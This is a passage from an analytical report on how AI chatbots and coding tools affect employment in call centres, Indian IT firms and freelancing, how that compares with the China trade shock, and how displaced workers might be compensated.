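| Agent in Manila, for American customers | $2.00 | 36% |
| Agent in Manila, for Filipino customers | $1.00 | 20% |

As chatbots improve, firms will probably replace agents in rich countries first, where some companies have kept even simple calls at home, then offshore agents, and finally local agents in poorer countries. This order depends on the assumption that an annoyed customer costs every firm $3. A Philippine bank probably loses less than an American insurer when a customer gives up, and if it lost only $1, it would accept a chatbot failure rate of up to 40%.

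### Call centres worldwide and in the Philippines

Call centres show the clearest measured fall in employment. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, reports that the number of call-centre workers worldwide is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The company tracks workforces through online professional profiles and job postings. In its 70 quarterly readings since 2009, the number was lower than a year earlier only in the last eight, and the latest fall was the steepest.

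The decline started in high-income countries, as the example would predict, and coincided with the arrival of AI chatbots. Other things also changed after 2023, so the timing alone proves little. Revelio Labs provides better evidence by comparing call centres with other office work in middle-income countries. Employment in the two used to grow in step, but since the launch of ChatGPT, call-centre employment has stalled or declined while other white-collar employment has kept growing. A general slowdown would have hurt both, but a change that affects only call centres, such as customers switching to companies' apps, would produce the same pattern as AI.

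Ordinary offshoring would not reduce the global total, because a job that left Ohio would reappear in Manila, but it could reduce the measured total. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, use data from the same company and warn that its coverage is strongest for large firms and technical workers in North America and Europe. If a worker with an online profile loses work to a worker without one, the count may fall even if the number of jobs stays the same.

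The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a Straits Times column by the economist J.C. Punongbayan. Its largest segment, contact centres and business process work, added about 60,000 workers that year to reach 1.68 million. *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion* (Quiambao, 2026) reports that the segment's trade association thinks AI is helping to create new services and kinds of job.

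Both sets of figures can be right, for several reasons.

- They cover different places. The IMF paper discussed below puts the Philippines at about 15% of the global outsourcing market. Suppose it also had 15 of every 100 call-centre workers in 2023 and had since grown by 8%. For the world total to be 5.3% lower, the other 85 would have to have fallen to between 78 and 79, a drop of nearly 8%.
- They cover different work. The Philippine segment includes back-office jobs such as accounting, which may be growing while telephone work is not.
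- They cover different periods. The Philippine growth is for 2025, and Revelio's steepest fall is in the latest quarter of 2026.

The sources also have different incentives, since an industry association has reason to prefer figures that make its industry look healthy, while a workforce data company benefits from publishing figures that attract attention.

As with the occupations that Blinder ranked, a growing total can hide displaced workers, and Punongbayan adds that the industry might have grown faster without AI. The TTEC case may be an example of hidden displacement. Philippine employers can suspend workers for up to six months on "floating status" without formally ending their employment. Ammachchi writes that companies rarely announce layoffs because doing so can attract regulators. Former TTEC employees told the labour department that they had lost their jobs because Verizon, an American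 telephone company, ended its contract. Even if they are right, Verizon could have moved the calls to software, to another supplier or back to the United States.

Growth in the industry is slowing, as the table of Ammachchi's figures shows.

| Year | Growth in revenue | Growth in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9.2% | 8.2% |
| 2025 (expected) | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 5.3% | 3.6% |

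Ammachchi says revenue has grown faster than jobs because suppliers are automating more and clients increasingly pay for results instead of hours. But revenue per worker rose by only about 0.9% in 2023 and 0.6% in 2025, less than American inflation in either year. If the industry were rapidly replacing agents with software, revenue per worker would normally rise much more. These figures cannot rule out, however, that clients are taking most of the saving in lower prices.

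Other outsourcing countries have had mixed results. South Africa's industry body counted 26,346 new jobs serving foreign clients in the 2025/26 financial year, its best result since 2018 (Mzekandaba, 2026, *GBS sector stands firm amid jobs crunch, AI wave*). Jamaica's industry body recalled its founding president in July 2026 to revive the industry, and it plans to win back 10,000 jobs (Sharma, 2026, *QA*). Jamaica may have lost those jobs to AI, but it may also have lost them to South Africa or the Philippines, which compete for the same clients.

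Revelio followed people in middle-income countries who moved from call centres to other jobs. Only 10.8% went into better-paid fields such as technical support or software, where median pay rose by 7% to 13%. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. These figures include people who left by choice, so those who lost their jobs may have done worse.

### Hiring at Indian IT companies

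India's large IT companies write and maintain software for foreign clients, so AI coding tools ought to threaten them early. The five largest still added 16,055 people between April and September 2026, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026).

Most of that increase came from three companies in one quarter. Dhruvaraj (2026) reports in *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* that Tata Consultancy Services grew by 4,258 employees to 598,056 between July and September. Infosys grew by 4,480 and HCLTech by 6,450 in the same quarter. The three companies together added 15,188 people, so all other changes at the five companies over the six months added fewer than 900.

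Headcount at Infosys and HCLTech grew only slightly over the year. Infosys had 332,542 employees at the end of September, 551 more than a year before, according to EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (2026). HCLTech lost 3,292 people in the June quarter before its large gain, and grew by 1.6% over the year. Experts cited in Das's *India's Top IT Firms Add 16,055 Employees* (2026) do not think the recent increase means that steady demand has returned.

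The number of new graduates hired is more relevant to entry-level work. HCLTech hired 1,712 in the March quarter, 1,056 in the June quarter and 6,136 in the September quarter, according to IANS's *HCLTech adds 6,450 employees in Q2, highest quarterly hiring in 16 quarters* (2026). A company that had found a permanent substitute for junior programmers would be unlikely to hire so many. But graduate hiring rises and falls with new contracts, and one good quarter is weak evidence about the next few years.

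Hiring can also change a lot while the size of the workforce stays stable. Infosys's IT services business had a voluntary attrition rate of 12.7% in the year to September. If the rate was similar across the whole company, about 42,000 people left by choice. Infosys could therefore shrink by tens of thousands of jobs a year without dismissing anyone, by not replacing those who leave. The people harmed would be graduates who never received an offer, and no record would identify them.

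Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI's effect on American workers may be appearing as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment. The Straits Times column cites a Stanford study of payroll data to June 2026, which found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 lagged in occupations exposed to AI compared with less exposed ones, largely because of weaker hiring. The researchers call their results descriptive, not causal. The column also cites a Yale Budget Lab assessment that found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in American employment.

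### AI coding tools and hiring in India

Technical hiring was already falling in 2022, before companies could buy the new tools, and this weakens comparisons of exposed and unexposed occupations. Raymond and Dillon deal with this problem better than most, and also compare hiring in India with hiring in companies' home countries.

They studied GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests and explains code, at 5,414 multinational companies with headquarters in the Americas or Europe. These companies employ 38% of American programmers. All of them already used GitHub, a platform for storing and reviewing code, and reviewed their contracts with it on a fixed schedule. Copilot went on sale to companies in January 2023, and a company could buy it most easily at its next contract review, when its lawyers, security staff and buyers were already meeting. Contracts signed before Copilot existed set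 the review dates, so the dates should be unrelated to a company's plans for hiring programmers.

The method works in three steps.

1. Compare companies that have had their first review since the launch with companies that are still waiting for theirs. After a year, the reviewed companies were 19.3 percentage points more likely to have bought Copilot.
2. Compare the two groups' hiring. After a year, the reviewed companies were hiring 7.6% fewer technical workers.
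3. Divide the hiring difference by the adoption difference, because most of the reviewed companies had not bought Copilot as a result of the review. For quarterly hiring, this gives a fall of 29% among the companies that did.

The 7.6% estimate is fairly reliable, but the 29% estimate is much less so because its margin of error runs from a fall of about 61% to a rise of about 9%.

Raymond and Dillon tested other explanations. Contract reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, so the reviews do not simply coincide with annual budget cuts. Hiring of accountants did not fall after the reviews either, which makes a general hiring freeze unlikely.

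The companies cut back on hiring without pushing out existing workers. Departures of technical workers rose by a statistically insignificant 2.9%, and the data rule out a rise of more than about 12%. After a year, the companies had about 1.6% fewer technical workers, a difference too small to distinguish from no change. Among companies that bought Copilot because of a review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, while hiring of experienced ones showed no clear change.

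The study found slower hiring but no measurable displacement of people who already had jobs. Quarterly technical hiring at these companies fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024. Copilot accounts for only part of that fall, between 10% and 51%, depending on how far the estimate applies to companies that bought the tool without waiting for a review.

For India, the researchers looked at the 4,509 companies that already employed people there. AI could have moved work to India, because a coding assistant helps with language and explains an unfamiliar codebase to engineers who cannot ask a colleague at headquarters. It could also have moved work out of India, because companies tend to send abroad the tasks they can specify precisely, which are also easier for AI to do.

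| Technical hiring, a year after the review | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| In the headquarters country | −2.9% |
| In India | −5.8% |

The two estimates are statistically indistinguishable. The estimate for India has a standard error of 0.189 log points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 35% to a rise of about 36%. It is no evidence of a shift towards India, but it is far too imprecise to rule one out. The study also counts only a company's own employees. If an American bank stopped hiring programmers and gave the work to Infosys, the bank's hiring would fall in both countries, and the data would miss the replacement jobs at Infosys in India.

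The data end in June 2025, when Copilot mostly completed lines of code and answered questions. Raymond and Dillon note that newer AI agents, which carry out whole engineering tasks, could replace more people, including more senior ones.

The evidence that AI can make work easier to trade across borders is stronger than the evidence that it has done so on a large scale. In August 2026, Fortune reported on research that found eBay's machine translation of listings raised international exports by 17.5%. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told the magazine that something similar may now be happening with labour, which is easier to trade when language is less of an obstacle. In a large call centre, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15%, with the largest gains among less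 experienced agents.

If offshore agents resemble less experienced ones, the assistant should help them more than it helps agents in Ohio, which is the condition for work to move. Work may still not move, because companies can respond to the higher productivity by hiring fewer offshore agents. In experiments, AI tools help novices most, yet companies that bought Copilot hired fewer novices.

### Freelancers

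Employers can reduce staff gradually by not replacing people who leave, but someone who buys logos from a freelancer in Dhaka can stop the next day. As expected, the effect of AI has shown up sooner on online freelancing platforms than on company payrolls.

*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (Hasan, 2026) summarises the main platform studies. Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, job posts for writing and coding that AI could easily do had fallen by 21% relative to manual-intensive work. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators appeared. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that freelancers in writing-related occupations got 2.0% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less. Earnings per job therefore fell by about 3%, so clients were either paying less for the same work or buying smaller pieces of it.

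These studies measure demand on a platform. A freelancer has no employer, so nobody records a layoff, and someone who loses half of their clients still counts as a freelancer. The figures also cover freelancers in general, so they do not show how much of the loss fell on people in poorer countries.

Hasan interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in mid-2025. Of these, 21 used generative AI in their work, and 16 said it was replacing freelance work, including 13 of those who used it. One graphic designer said a logo that used to take three to five days now takes AI at most 15 minutes. Another freelancer said the people he worked with had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than five dollars, but people were now charging one, two or three. He mainly blamed inexperienced newcomers who underbid and, to a lesser extent, design websites and AI.

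AI can lower pay even when a person still does the work. A woman who does marketing for foreign clients said that when she asks why an offer is low, they tell her, "I can do this with AI, too." A web developer said that some clients build 60% to 70% of a software project with AI and then need a fairly senior developer for the rest.

Hasan calls the result an "adoption bind". Each freelancer uses AI to keep up, but competitors and clients have the same tools, and the price of a task falls with the time it takes. In the insurer's terms, AI makes offshore workers better at the job and cheaper to replace at the same time. The interviews are evidence that this could happen, but they don't show how common it is. Most of the 30 interviewees were students, only three described pressure on prices directly, and none said that their own use of AI had lowered what they charged.

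### Forecasts, and AI services bought from abroad

Forecasts for the outsourcing industry have been much gloomier than its record so far. In 2017, the International Labour Organization estimated that 89% of Philippine outsourcing workers were at high risk of automation, but the industry has grown since then. The industry's association has now lowered its employment forecast for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to between 1.85 million and 2.14 million. The bottom of that range is below the 1.9 million employed in 2025. Punongbayan points out that reaching 2.5 million would have needed growth of about 9.6% a year, so the cut partly corrects an old, optimistic target.

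US policy could also make the forecast wrong. Members of Congress have proposed a Keep Call Centers in America Bill, and the Federal Communications Commission has made its own proposals to bring calls back to the country. Clients may put off expanding in the Philippines in case either succeeds, and in the hiring figures that delay would look the same as AI displacement.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market* (Cucio and Hennig, 2025), an IMF study, estimates exposure to AI and does not forecast job losses. It gives each occupation two scores and applies them to a national survey of workers from October 2022. One score measures how far AI's abilities overlap with those the job requires. The other, called complementarity, measures how likely AI is to support the worker instead of replacing them, based on factors such as responsibility, the need to communicate and the cost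 of mistakes. A score counts as high if it is above the median for all occupations.

About a third of Filipino workers had high exposure to AI, and 61% of those also had high complementarity. The other 39%, or 14% of all workers, had jobs that AI could do much of and little to protect them from being replaced. This group includes outsourcing workers, but they make up only about 3% of the workforce, so nearly four-fifths of the workers at risk have other jobs, many of them clerical. Outsourcing still matters more to the economy than its share of jobs suggests. Its revenue in 2023 equalled 7.4% of GDP, about as much as Filipinos abroad sent home.

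For those other workers, the threat would come mainly from employers at home who buy AI, much of it from foreign companies. There is little direct evidence on whether this has begun. Some earlier research that Cucio and Hennig review suggests otherwise, though it is mostly about earlier technology. Philippine firms that adopted automation were more likely to hire than to lay people off, and in India displacement was mainly in older firms that had not adopted AI. The Philippine labour department has acknowledged that some Filipinos are already losing jobs to AI, without separating those who served foreign customers from those who served local ones.

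Low wages should slow this route, as they did in the bank example, and so should a smaller share of office jobs. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) calculates the workforce's average exposure to AI in 141 countries. Exposure is higher in richer countries, mainly because more of their people work in offices. Office and other knowledge-intensive work accounts for 61% of employment in the United States and 14% in India. Average white-collar pay, adjusted for local prices, is $7,778 a month in the United States and $1,740 in India, so an Indian employer also saves less by replacing a worker with AI.

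A national average can mislead in a country like India, where white-collar workers are 14% of the employed but earn 30% of all wages. Job losses among them would reduce the country's income far more than the number of jobs suggests.

Murugan and colleagues also consider people who depend on relatives working abroad. Money sent home from Russia equals 37% of Tajikistan's GDP. Remittances make up a quarter of GDP in Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador, and more than 80% of them come from the United States. If AI reduced earnings in Russia or the United States, families in these countries would lose income even if AI had little effect on their own labour markets. The calculation probably overstates the danger, because it uses the whole host country's exposure to AI, and many migrants do building, cleaning or farm work that AI does not yet do. But a Honduran family that did lose its remittances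 would have no employer, at home or abroad, to make a claim against.

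## How far AI displacement resembles the China shock

AI has so far mostly slowed hiring, and no American town has lost nearly as large a share of its jobs to AI as Hickory lost to imports. Economists disagree about whether any will. *AI versus the China Shock*, a June 2026 paper from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, argues in detail that AI will do less lasting harm in the United States than the China shock did. Adam Ozimek, a co-author, earlier checked Blinder's forecast about offshoring.

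### Who is exposed

The think tank measured exposure to China by how much Chinese imports grew between 1991 and 2007 as a share of each industry's output. Exposure was zero for 82% of American workers and under 15 percentage points for another 14%. The remaining 5% or so worked in industries with larger increases, such as computers (54 points), toys and sporting goods (70) and footwear (77). This group was about 6 million people, or about a third of all manufacturing workers.

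There are no imports to count for AI, so the think tank used ratings that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. Human experts and an early version of GPT-4 judged whether AI, with extra software if necessary, could at least halve the time each task takes. Nobody knows how many of a job's tasks AI must take over before the job is at risk, so the think tank tried several cut-offs. The broadest group consists of jobs in which AI could do at least half the tasks.

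| | Most exposed to China | Most exposed to AI, broadest group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all workers | 5% | 27% |
| High school diploma or less | More than half | 17% |
| Advanced degree | 6% | 18% |
| In the top third of earners | About a third | 43% |

The contrast is sharper with a stricter cut-off. Workers for whom AI could do at least 90% of tasks make up under 1% of the workforce, and nearly two-thirds of them are in the top third of earners. Americans have become better educated since the early 1990s, but that explains only part of the education gap. Workers exposed to Chinese imports were 10.4 percentage points more likely than other workers of their time to have stopped at high school, while the groups exposed to AI are 14 to 24 points less likely than today's average worker to have done so.

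The China shock hurt low-wage workers far more than high-wage ones. Other shocks followed a similar pattern. Danny Yagan found that people with the highest earnings before the Great Recession were the least likely to be jobless in 2015, and educated workers also coped better with the decline of coal mining.

### Where they live

The 10 commuting zones most exposed to Chinese imports had about 5.8 times the exposure of the average zone, and the next 40 had about 3.2 times. The 10 zones most exposed to AI have only about 1.2 times the average exposure. They also have far more college graduates than average, whereas the zones most exposed to Chinese imports had slightly fewer.

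The think tank argues that job losses are much easier to absorb when they are spread out. Employers in the United States cut roughly 30 million jobs a year through layoffs and closures, and most of those workers find other work. The jobs lost to China would have added little to that total if spread across the country, but they were concentrated in places like furniture towns, where they were a large part of the local economy.

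In Noema's *How The ‘AI Job Shock’ Will Differ From The ‘China Trade Shock’*, Autor notes that the United States has already lost millions of clerical jobs without anyone speaking of a clerical shock, because "there is no clerical capital of America to see it disappear". He also expects AI to change tasks in most industries rather than wipe out whole industries at once, as Chinese competition did.

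The clerical example shows that scattered job losses attract little attention, but it doesn't show that the clerks were all right.

### What the exposure measure can and cannot predict

The China figures measure imports that arrived, while the AI figures measure what the technology could do, before anyone knows which employers will use it and for what. A fair comparison would need a 1991 list of everything China might one day make, which would have covered many more factories in many more towns than the import figures do.

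The choice of measure also limits how much exposure can appear to vary between zones. If the average zone has 27% of its workers in the broadest group, a zone where every worker was exposed would have only 3.7 times the average, so no zone could reach 5.8 times.

Suppose that Penbrook, an invented town, has a large insurance claims office, and that both Penbrook and the average zone have 10,000 workers.

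| | Average zone | Penbrook | Penbrook compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers for whom AI could do half their tasks | 2,700 | 3,240 | 1.2 times |
| Of these, insurance claims clerks | 100 | 800 | 8 times |
| Jobs lost if AI eliminates half of claims jobs and no others | 50 | 400 | 8 times |

Penbrook looks ordinary on a map of AI exposure, but it would have a local crisis if AI replaced claims work first. Actual job losses from AI will probably be more concentrated than the figure of 1.2 suggests. They will probably still be less concentrated than the losses to China, because most occupations that AI threatens exist in every city, and few American towns depend on one kind of office work as heavily as Larkfield depends on furniture.

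Murugan and colleagues review another criticism of the ratings, that they average over tasks. If one task in a chain still needs a person, automating the rest may save little labour, so two occupations with the same score can have different futures. A job that keeps its difficult tasks may become better paid, while one that keeps only its easy tasks may become open to almost anyone. The Economic Innovation Group acknowledges most of this. The size of the exposed group is also uncertain, since Eloundou and colleagues themselves put the share of workers with at least half their tasks affected at about 19%, and the ratings date from a time when models could do much less than they can now.

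Employers also change what jobs contain, which a fixed rating for each occupation can't capture. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) used a language model to extract the tasks from 9.4 million American job advertisements posted between January 2021 and June 2025. The model also judged how far AI could speed up each task. Average exposure fell during 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023 onwards, 52% of the decline came from employers advertising fewer of the exposed kinds of job, and 39% came from rewriting jobs of the same kind to include less work that AI could speed up. The rest came from the two changes combined.

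The rewriting supports the think tank's optimism because the redesigned jobs still exist, but the shift in hiring leaves people who trained for exposed work with fewer vacancies to apply for. The study can't show that AI caused the pattern it describes, because hiring for technical jobs, which are among the most exposed, was already falling.

### Whether educated workers would adjust as well again

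The think tank's conclusion depends on educated workers adjusting to AI as they adjusted to earlier shocks. Well-paid factory workers escaped the China shock largely by leaving manufacturing, which they could do because most Americans worked in industries that Chinese imports hadn't touched.

An accountant who loses her job to AI could end up like the low-wage workers in the China shock, who often moved to another factory that Chinese imports would soon threaten. The jobs that best fit her skills, in audit, payroll or bank compliance, are exposed to the same software. Eloundou and colleagues estimate that about 80% of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected. A tenth is not much, and a nurse whose notes AI drafts is in no danger of losing her job. Even so, the untouched part of the economy looks smaller than it was in the China shock, and many of the jobs there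 require a licence, an apprenticeship or physical work that a 50-year-old accountant may not manage. If many displaced office workers move into the same few occupations, they may also push down pay there.

The earlier shocks are a poor test of this. The Great Recession temporarily reduced demand for nearly everything, and then the old kinds of office job came back. Coal's decline left graduates free to use their degrees elsewhere. Even the record of low graduate unemployment, which the think tank traces back more than 80 years, comes from a period when employers wanted more and more graduates.

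The growth of service imports from India and China is a closer precedent, because it exposed educated Americans to foreign competition for their own kind of work. Liu and Trefler found a small average loss, which fits the think tank's view. But that average includes large losses among people who moved to lower-paying occupations or became unemployed, which give reason to doubt that a degree protects the people who lose their jobs.

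### Speed, scale and first jobs

The Economic Innovation Group also sets out an opposing case. Chinese competitors needed years to build factories, train workers and ship goods, but displacing someone who works on a laptop might require only installing an AI agent. And if most of the broadest group lost their jobs, the losses would far exceed those caused by Chinese competition.

The next table compares two hypothetical AI scenarios with the China shock. The figures are based on an assumed American workforce of about 160 million, so the broadest group contains about 43 million people.

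| | Jobs lost | Jobs lost per year | Addition to the usual 30 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| China shock, 2000 to 2007, high estimate | 2 million | 290,000 | 1% |
| AI eliminates a fifth of the exposed jobs in ten years | 8.6 million | 860,000 | 3% |
| AI eliminates half of the exposed jobs in three years | 21.6 million | 7.2 million | 24% |

In the slower scenario, AI eliminates four times as many jobs as the China shock did. The labour market might still cope if the losses were spread out, but it is hard to see how it would cope with the faster scenario. The usual 30 million job losses are manageable because other employers are hiring for similar work, which they wouldn't be in the faster scenario.

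The think tank considers the fast scenario unlikely because running AI on that scale takes data centres, which are slow to build and increasingly unpopular, and the price of computing equipment is already rising at the fastest pace since 1959. Monetary policy would also work better than it did against the China shock. A central bank sets one interest rate for the whole country, so it can do little when job losses are concentrated in a few furniture towns, but it can respond if spending falls everywhere. Large job losses would also come with rapid economic growth, which would raise demand for other workers.

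The hardware argument is a good reason to expect years instead of months, though it weakens as the data centres open. The monetary argument is only half right, because lower interest rates can increase spending but can't make employers want claims clerks again. Some former clerks would find work in the jobs that the extra spending supported, perhaps at much lower pay.

*Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (Oman Observer, 2026) reports that many economists have become less confident that AI poses only a small threat to jobs. This shift is weak evidence either way, because the profession's consensus did so badly on the China shock.

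The think tank's figures on education and pay cover only people who have jobs. They leave out graduates who can't get hired, even though AI's effect seems to be appearing in slower hiring. The China shock also shut out many young people who had never held a factory job. Graduates without a first job are educated, like the workers who recovered well from Chinese competition, but have little work experience, like those who recovered badly.

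The evidence on how employers treat junior jobs is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that advertisements for senior jobs were on average more exposed to AI than those for junior ones, and that employers changed their senior hiring earlier, mostly by advertising fewer of the exposed jobs. For junior jobs, employers changed both the mix of jobs they advertised and the content of those jobs. These findings don't fit the view that AI eliminates only entry-level jobs, but they do mean that entry-level jobs are changing while students are still training for the old ones.

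### What employers gain

Autor thinks the biggest difference between AI and the China shock is the effect on employers. *‘The gains will be substantial’* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes Chinese competition as "a pure negative competitive shock" for American firms. Competitors were suddenly selling the same goods for much less, and American firms could not match the price. AI lowers a firm's own costs, so many firms will experience it as higher productivity, but Autor still expects it to displace workers.

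Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, thinks the two shocks are much alike and finds this encouraging. Overall American unemployment stayed low after China joined the World Trade Organization, he argues, and cheap Chinese inputs helped to raise real manufacturing output by 50% between 2001 and 2024. He expects AI to create more jobs than it destroys, and points out that the number of American radiologists has grown by about 10% in a decade although AI can do part of their work. But his argument relies on national totals, which recovered after the China shock without much benefit to the displaced workers. There is also little evidence that cheap inputs led American factories to hire.

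If Autor is right, an American town is less likely to lose its employer altogether to AI than to Chinese imports. An insurer that replaces half its claims clerks still pays rent and local taxes, and could pay severance out of the money it saves, while a bankrupt furniture factory can do none of this. But the factory's owner cut jobs reluctantly and often wanted tariffs as much as the workers did, whereas the insurer has an incentive to cut as many jobs as the software allows.

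In this respect AI looks more like offshoring than import competition. The Danish manufacturers that offshored work also became more productive while they cut jobs. Autor's distinction is less clear when only some firms adopt the technology. A translation agency that uses AI well becomes more productive, and slower rivals can't match its prices.

### Manila and Bengaluru

The comparison with the China shock differs for countries that do office work for foreign clients, first in where the jobs are. According to Manila Bulletin's *Provinces now account for 30% of BPO jobs* (2022), the industry's association counted 1.44 million outsourcing workers in the Philippines at the end of 2021, of whom 29% worked outside Metro Manila, up from 24% in 2016. The capital region, with about one in eight Filipinos, had the other 71%.

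Official figures show somewhat less concentration. The Philippine Statistics Authority found that Metro Manila had 57.3% of the jobs in administrative and support services in 2021, down from 63.0% in the authority's *2018 Census of Philippine Business and Industry*. Central Visayas, the region around Cebu, was second in 2021 with 13.9%. Call centres provide over half of the jobs in this category, but the rest include security guards and temporary staff, who work all over the country, so the figures probably understate how concentrated call centres are.

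Outsourcing work is also concentrated by type. The Philippine Statistics Authority's *2021 Annual Survey of Philippine Business and Industry* (2023) counted 849,058 outsourcing workers, far fewer than the industry's own total, perhaps because the survey covers only formal businesses and sorts each by its main activity. Of these workers, 54.8% were in customer relationship management and 17.5% in sales and marketing, including telephone sales. American clients supplied 64% of the industry's foreign revenue. A chatbot that handled American customer calls well would threaten much of the industry at once, as cheap Chinese furniture threatened most of Hickory's employers.

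India's software exports are even more concentrated. Software Technology Parks of India, a government body, breaks down its registered exporters' sales by state in its *Annual Report 2024-2025*. Karnataka, whose capital is Bengaluru, accounted for 43%, Maharashtra for 20% and Telangana for 13%. Karnataka has only about 5% of India's people, according to NITI Aayog's *Macro and Fiscal Landscape of the State of Karnataka* (2025). Bihar, one of the most populous states, exported about $660,000 worth that year.

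Nearly all of Karnataka's share comes from Bengaluru. A state minister told legislators that he expected exports of ₹5.5 trillion in 2025-26, and the amounts he gave for the state's other cities, as Bizz Buzz reported them, add up to less than 2% of that. The state's IT secretary gave a roughly consistent figure in India Seatrade News (2026), putting Bengaluru at nearly 40% of India's IT exports.

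These figures measure export value rather than jobs, and they cover only registered exporters, who account for a little over half of the industry's exports. Bengaluru's share of the 5.8 million people the industry employs directly is probably smaller. But few of the jobs are in small towns. Digital India's *Software Technology Park of India (STPI) Network Fuels Tech Growth* puts employment at registered exporters outside the metropolitan cities at only 298,250 in March 2025.

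Manila and Bengaluru, however, are huge cities with many kinds of employer, while the China shock did its worst damage in smaller places that depended on a few industries and had few graduates. On that evidence, someone who loses a call-centre job in Manila has better prospects than a furniture worker had in Hickory, North Carolina. The danger is greater in the provincial cities to which Philippine companies have been moving work. The average customer relationship business in the 2021 survey had 1,043 workers at a single site, so closing one in a small city would resemble closing a factory.

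The workers differ from those in either American shock. In 2016, 64.7% of Philippine outsourcing workers were aged 30 or under and 54.3% were women, according to the Philippine Statistics Authority's *2015/2016 Industry Profile* (2018), which found no unionised workplace in the industry. Young workers can retrain or move more easily, but they have short work histories, and nobody negotiates for these workers when a contract ends. By Murugan and colleagues' measure, women are more exposed to AI than men in the Philippines but less exposed in India, where more women work in farming and household businesses.

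Philippine outsourcing workers also have more pay to lose than most other workers around them. They earned about 440,000 pesos on average in 2021, compared with 294,000 in administrative and support services as a whole. In the United States, well-paid workers tended to recover easily from the China shock, largely because they could find similar pay in another industry. A call-centre agent in Cebu may be well paid only because the customer is an American company, and so may not find similar pay elsewhere.

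The reverse of Autor's point about employers is true for these countries. When an insurer in Ohio buys a chatbot, the insurer gets the higher productivity, and its supplier in Manila faces a competitor charging 70 cents for work that used to bring in $2. The supplier is in the position of an American furniture factory facing cheap Chinese chairs. Unlike the factory, which could not easily make a similar switch, the supplier can try to sell AI services itself, and some are trying. But it may then need far fewer agents, and the American client may keep most of the saving.

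Monetary policy also helps less. The Philippine central bank can cut interest rates to support spending at home, but that won't lead an insurer in Ohio to keep its calls in Manila. A weaker peso might, since it would make the agents cheaper in dollars, but only for queries where the chatbot's advantage is small.

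## How a country could compensate workers displaced by AI

Suppose a company closes a call centre in Ohio and lays off all 200 agents. Half answered billing questions, and the company has moved that work to its own office in Manila. The other half told customers when their payments were due, which an AI system now does. The United States has no scheme for either group beyond ordinary unemployment insurance. Leibenluft notes that members of Congress, academics and AI companies have all pointed to Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) as a model for a new scheme. A useful test of that model is how TAA would have treated these 200 people.

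### Who would have qualified under TAA

TAA's broadest rules date from 2009, when the programme first covered service workers. They could qualify if their employer had moved the service abroad, or had started buying it from abroad, and this had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs, even if it was not the main cause. The Labor Department certified groups of workers, so eligibility would have depended largely on how the investigator defined the group.

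| What happened | Billing agents | Payment agents |
|---|---|---|
| The investigator treats the two teams as separate groups | Qualify | Don't qualify |
| The investigator treats the whole centre as one group | Qualify | Probably qualify |
| The teams are separate groups, and the AI system comes from a Canadian supplier | Qualify | Could argue that their employer now buys the service abroad |
| The AI system, from an American supplier, takes over all the calls | Don't qualify | Don't qualify |

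The agents lose the same amount in every row, but their eligibility depends on how the company organises its teams and which software supplier it chooses. If each agent had taken both kinds of call, the investigator could not have separated the teams, and all 200 agents would probably have qualified.

A scheme that covered only AI displacement would reverse the problem. The payment agents would qualify and the billing agents would not, unless they could show that the company moved their calls only because an AI assistant had made the Manila staff good enough to take them. That may well be true, but they would need the company's internal comparisons to prove it.

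Offshoring leaves some evidence, such as a new office or a contract with a foreign supplier, but AI often leaves less. A company may install a chatbot, find that fewer calls reach its agents, and cut staff a year later when a client leaves. Even its managers might not know how many of those jobs AI eliminated. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, questions the assumption in several congressional bills that layoffs can be reliably attributed to AI.

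### Paying for the cause or for the loss

A universal scheme pays displaced workers whatever the cause, so no one has to establish why they lost their jobs. The obvious objection is its cost. TAA spent about $27,000 per worker between 2009 and 2022. The table applies that figure to the slower of the two hypothetical AI scenarios, in which AI eliminates 8.6 million jobs over ten years, and to the roughly 20 million layoffs and discharges that the Bureau of Labor Statistics records in a normal year. The Bureau's count is lower than the Economic Innovation Group's 30 million.

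| Who gets help | People a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone displaced by AI, and nobody else | 860,000 | $23 billion |
| Everyone laid off | 20 million | $540 billion |
| One in ten of those laid off | 2 million | $54 billion |

No government would pay the amount in the middle row, or need to, because most laid-off workers find jobs before they would draw much support. The last row assumes that one in ten doesn't. That share is a guess, and the true cost depends heavily on it. The first row is also too simple, because it assumes that officials can identify exactly the right 860,000 people and that all of them apply.

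A universal scheme can still be selective if it pays according to the size of the loss. Wage insurance pays nothing to someone who finds a job with equal pay, and unemployment benefits that can last a long time cost little for someone who is back at work in a month. Neither requires anyone to find out why the worker lost the old job.

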